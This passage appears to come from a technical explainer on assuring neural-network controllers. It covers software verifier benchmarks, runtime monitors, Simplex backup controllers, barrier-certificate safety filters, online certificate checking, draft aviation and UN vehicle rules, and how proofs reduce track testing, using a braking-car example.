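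Another approach is to verify the program that runs on the computer instead of an idealised network. Manino and colleagues wrote 912 small C programs containing neural networks or parts of them. The correct verdict was known for nearly all of the programs. They ran eight general-purpose software verifiers on each program for up to 15 minutes. On average, the verifiers gave a correct verdict in 11 per cent of cases and a wrong one in 3 per cent. CBMC gave the most correct verdicts, 371, but also 121 wrong ones. ESBMC gave 162 correct verdicts and no wrong ones.

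The results were worse for controllers. The benchmark includes 296 checks on networks trained by reinforcement learning to balance a pole, fly an aircraft into formation and dock a spacecraft. CBMC settled 80 of them, and the other seven tools settled none. For now, combining a proof about the idealised network with a bound on the rounding error is more practical than verifying the whole program.

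### Monitors and fallback controllers

Some of the six premises can be checked while the system is running. The simplest check is a range monitor, which compares each measured state with the range covered by the proof. It works only if the sensors are accurate and the alarm sounds while there is still time to act. At 20 m/s, the car needs 40 m to stop, so an alarm that sounds 35 m from the wall comes too late.

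The Simplex design pairs the alarm with a second controller. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, describe it as an active controller that makes the normal decisions and a backup that can override them. The backup can be much simpler than the learned policy, since it only has to keep the system safe. Engineers can then verify the backup and the switching rule without verifying the learned policy.

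For the car, the backup is full braking, which works from any state where d ≥ v²/10. If the controller acts every 0.1 seconds, the switching rule must ask whether the backup would still work at the next reading. It therefore hands over to the backup as soon as

d − 0.1v < v²/10.

When the car starts at 20.1 m/s from 60 m away, the backup takes over at 41.91 m, one reading before the learned policy would brake, and the car stops with 1.5 m to spare. At 19 m/s or less, the backup never needs to intervene. The car is safe whatever the learned policy does, as long as it starts in a state where the backup works.

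This protection still depends on the brakes and sensors. If the distance sensor overestimates the distance, both controllers act on the same error. To allow for a wet road, engineers can assume braking of only 4.5 m/s² in the switching rule. The backup may then take over at any speed above 17.1 m/s, even on a dry road, where the learned policy is safe up to 19 m/s.

Such false alarms may make a vehicle stop unnecessarily and be hit from behind, or make a drone land before it has finished its mission. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour, so even if one check in a million gives a false alarm, the system will stop needlessly about once every 28 hours.

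### Safety filters

A safety filter lets a learned policy's action through if it is safe and otherwise replaces it with a safe one. Wang and Zhu use such a filter, also called a shield, during training. They compute a set of states in which a simpler controller is provably safe under a learned model. If the neural policy's action might lead out of that set, the shield substitutes the simpler controller's action. In their tests, policies trained this way broke the safety requirement far less often than those trained with earlier methods. The shield cannot protect the first round of training because it needs data from that round to build its model.

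Other filters use a barrier certificate B, whose value must not fall below zero. The filter requires every action to satisfy

rate of change of B + αB ≥ 0,

where the constant α determines how quickly the system may approach the edge of the safe set. With B = d − v²/10 and braking at u m/s², the rate of change is −v + uv/5, so the filter requires

u ≥ 5(1 − αB/v).

With α = 1 per second, the filter starts to brake a 15 m/s car gently at 37.5 m, although the learned policy would brake safely at 30 m. With α = 10, the filter would not intervene until 24 m, after the policy has already braked. At 20.1 m/s, the filter with α = 10 starts braking at 42.4 m and prevents the crash. A larger α reduces unnecessary corrections, but a controller that acts every 0.1 seconds cannot safely use an α above 10, because B could fall below zero between readings.

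The filter is only as reliable as its certificate. Henzinger and colleagues point out that one earlier method offered no guarantee of correctness because it used formally unverified barrier functions.

### Verifying a certificate along the current path

Verifying a certificate everywhere may be infeasible, but a system visits only a small part of its state space. A grid over six variables can have 10¹² points, while a single path through it needs only about 100. Henzinger and colleagues therefore check the certificate during operation, in the region the system could reach soon. Their method needs the system's dynamics and limits on the controller's actions, but not the controller itself:

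1. From the current state, it computes an over-approximation of all the states the system could reach within a chosen time.
2. If this set contains no failure state, the check is complete.
3. Otherwise, it searches between the current state and a failure state for a point where the certificate is zero.
4. It checks the certificate's conditions around that point and in neighbouring parts of the boundary within reach. The certificate is a ReLU network, so the conditions are linear within each part.
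5. If any condition fails, it raises an alarm, and a fallback can take over.

Each result arrives slightly late and must remain valid until the next one. If checks run every 0.1 seconds and the fallback needs h seconds, each check must therefore cover the next h + 0.2 seconds. A car at 20 m/s takes four seconds to stop, so its monitor would need to cover at least the next 4.2 seconds.

Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulation of one satellite approaching another, with six state variables and a control action every 0.1 seconds. For one certificate, a conventional verifier had not finished after two hours. The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, even when it looked 20 seconds ahead. However, the soundness proof requires every check to finish within the control interval, which an average does not establish. The slowest checks are likely to come near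 the edge of the certified set, where there are more pieces to examine and the least time to respond.

Looking further ahead also produces more alarms. With another certificate, which the conventional verifier had proved faulty, the monitor raised an alarm in 5 of 323 runs when it looked 4 seconds ahead and in 181 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. An alarm means that the certificate fails somewhere the satellite might go, which may be far from its actual path. The monitor also never returns to "safe" after it finds a violation. If the fallback is to abandon the approach, a 20-second setting would end more than half of the missions. The same alarms would do little harm in testing, where Henzinger and colleagues suggest using them to find counterexamples and repair the certificate.

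### What regulators accept

Aviation does not yet have a finished standard for certifying learned controllers. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for the industry, are jointly preparing one under the names ARP6983 and ED-324. As of early December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists it as a draft, with publication planned for 31 December.

The first issue of the standard will exclude many of the controllers discussed here. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), it covers only models that learn from labelled examples and do not change after deployment. This permits the kind of learning used to train a network to copy the ACAS Xu table, but excludes a policy that learned collision avoidance by trial and error. Reinforcement learning is left to a second issue, and publication of EUROCAE's analysis of what the standard lacks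 for it is planned for June 2027. The first issue also stops at assurance level C, the middle of five levels, so it cannot be used for functions whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic.

Within that scope, the draft requires evidence about the whole development process. Engineers must set performance and data-quality requirements at the system level and carry out the usual analysis of what each failure could cause. The more serious the effect of a failure, the more evidence they must supply. Existing standards still apply to the conventional software and hardware around the model.

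The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, linked to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, from the trade site Unmanned Airspace, describes the proposal as a first step, with a second planned for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) still presented the first proposal and a draft of its AI guidance as the current elements of its approach.

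Rules for cars are further along. On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that harmonises vehicle regulations adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules centre on a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe, with evidence for each step. The proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires manufacturers to test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, run a safety management system, and keep monitoring and reporting after the vehicles go on sale.

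According to a March 2026 meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said that the draft rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail criteria. Draft guidance also covers how manufacturers should show that their simulations are credible, the first of the six premises. A proof fits this approach as one piece of evidence, but the manufacturer still has to justify the premises that connect it to the vehicle. The motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), but called them the start of an evolving framework and not a definitive validation of the technology.

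### Combining proofs, tests and monitoring

A safety case for the car could support each premise with evidence gathered before deployment and a check that continues afterwards.

| Premise | Before deployment | During operation |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Measure braking on different surfaces and with different loads | Compare predicted and actual slowing |
| Sensing | Measure sensor errors and include them in the proof | Compare independent sensors |
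| Timing | Measure the longest delay on the deployed computer | Start the backup if the controller misses a deadline |
| Arithmetic | Bound the rounding error for the actual weights | Confirm that the software and hardware have not changed |
| Requirement | Review it against past accidents and test results | Investigate near misses |
| Range | State the limits of the proof | Monitor the limits and switch to the backup in time |

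A proof can also reduce the amount of testing. Suppose engineers prove the car safe between 0.84 and 17.59 m/s, with all the allowances in the first table, and rely on a monitor and a backup controller at other speeds. If all starting speeds up to 20.1 m/s are equally likely, one start in six falls outside the proven range, and the engineers can concentrate their track tests there. After 299 clean runs from those starts, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that at most 1 per cent of such starts fail, which is 0.17 per cent of all starts. Without the proof, they would need about 1,800 clean runs across the whole range to make the same claim. If the proof covered all but one start in 200, 299 clean runs outside the proven range would limit the overall failure rate as tightly as about 60,000 clean runs without the proof.

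These savings depend on the allowances being large enough, so the engineers also need some tests inside the proven range. A single crash there would show that a premise of the proof is false, which would be more informative than another crash at 20.1 m/s. The tests must also check for side effects of the backup, such as unnecessary stops in traffic.

Later changes affect different parts of the evidence. New network weights invalidate the tests of the learned policy and any proof about it, but not the brake measurements or the proof for the backup. A new graphics library doesn't change the weights, but it may change the order in which numbers are added and the response time, so engineers must repeat the arithmetic and timing checks. New brake pads can invalidate the model behind both controllers even if the software is unchanged.
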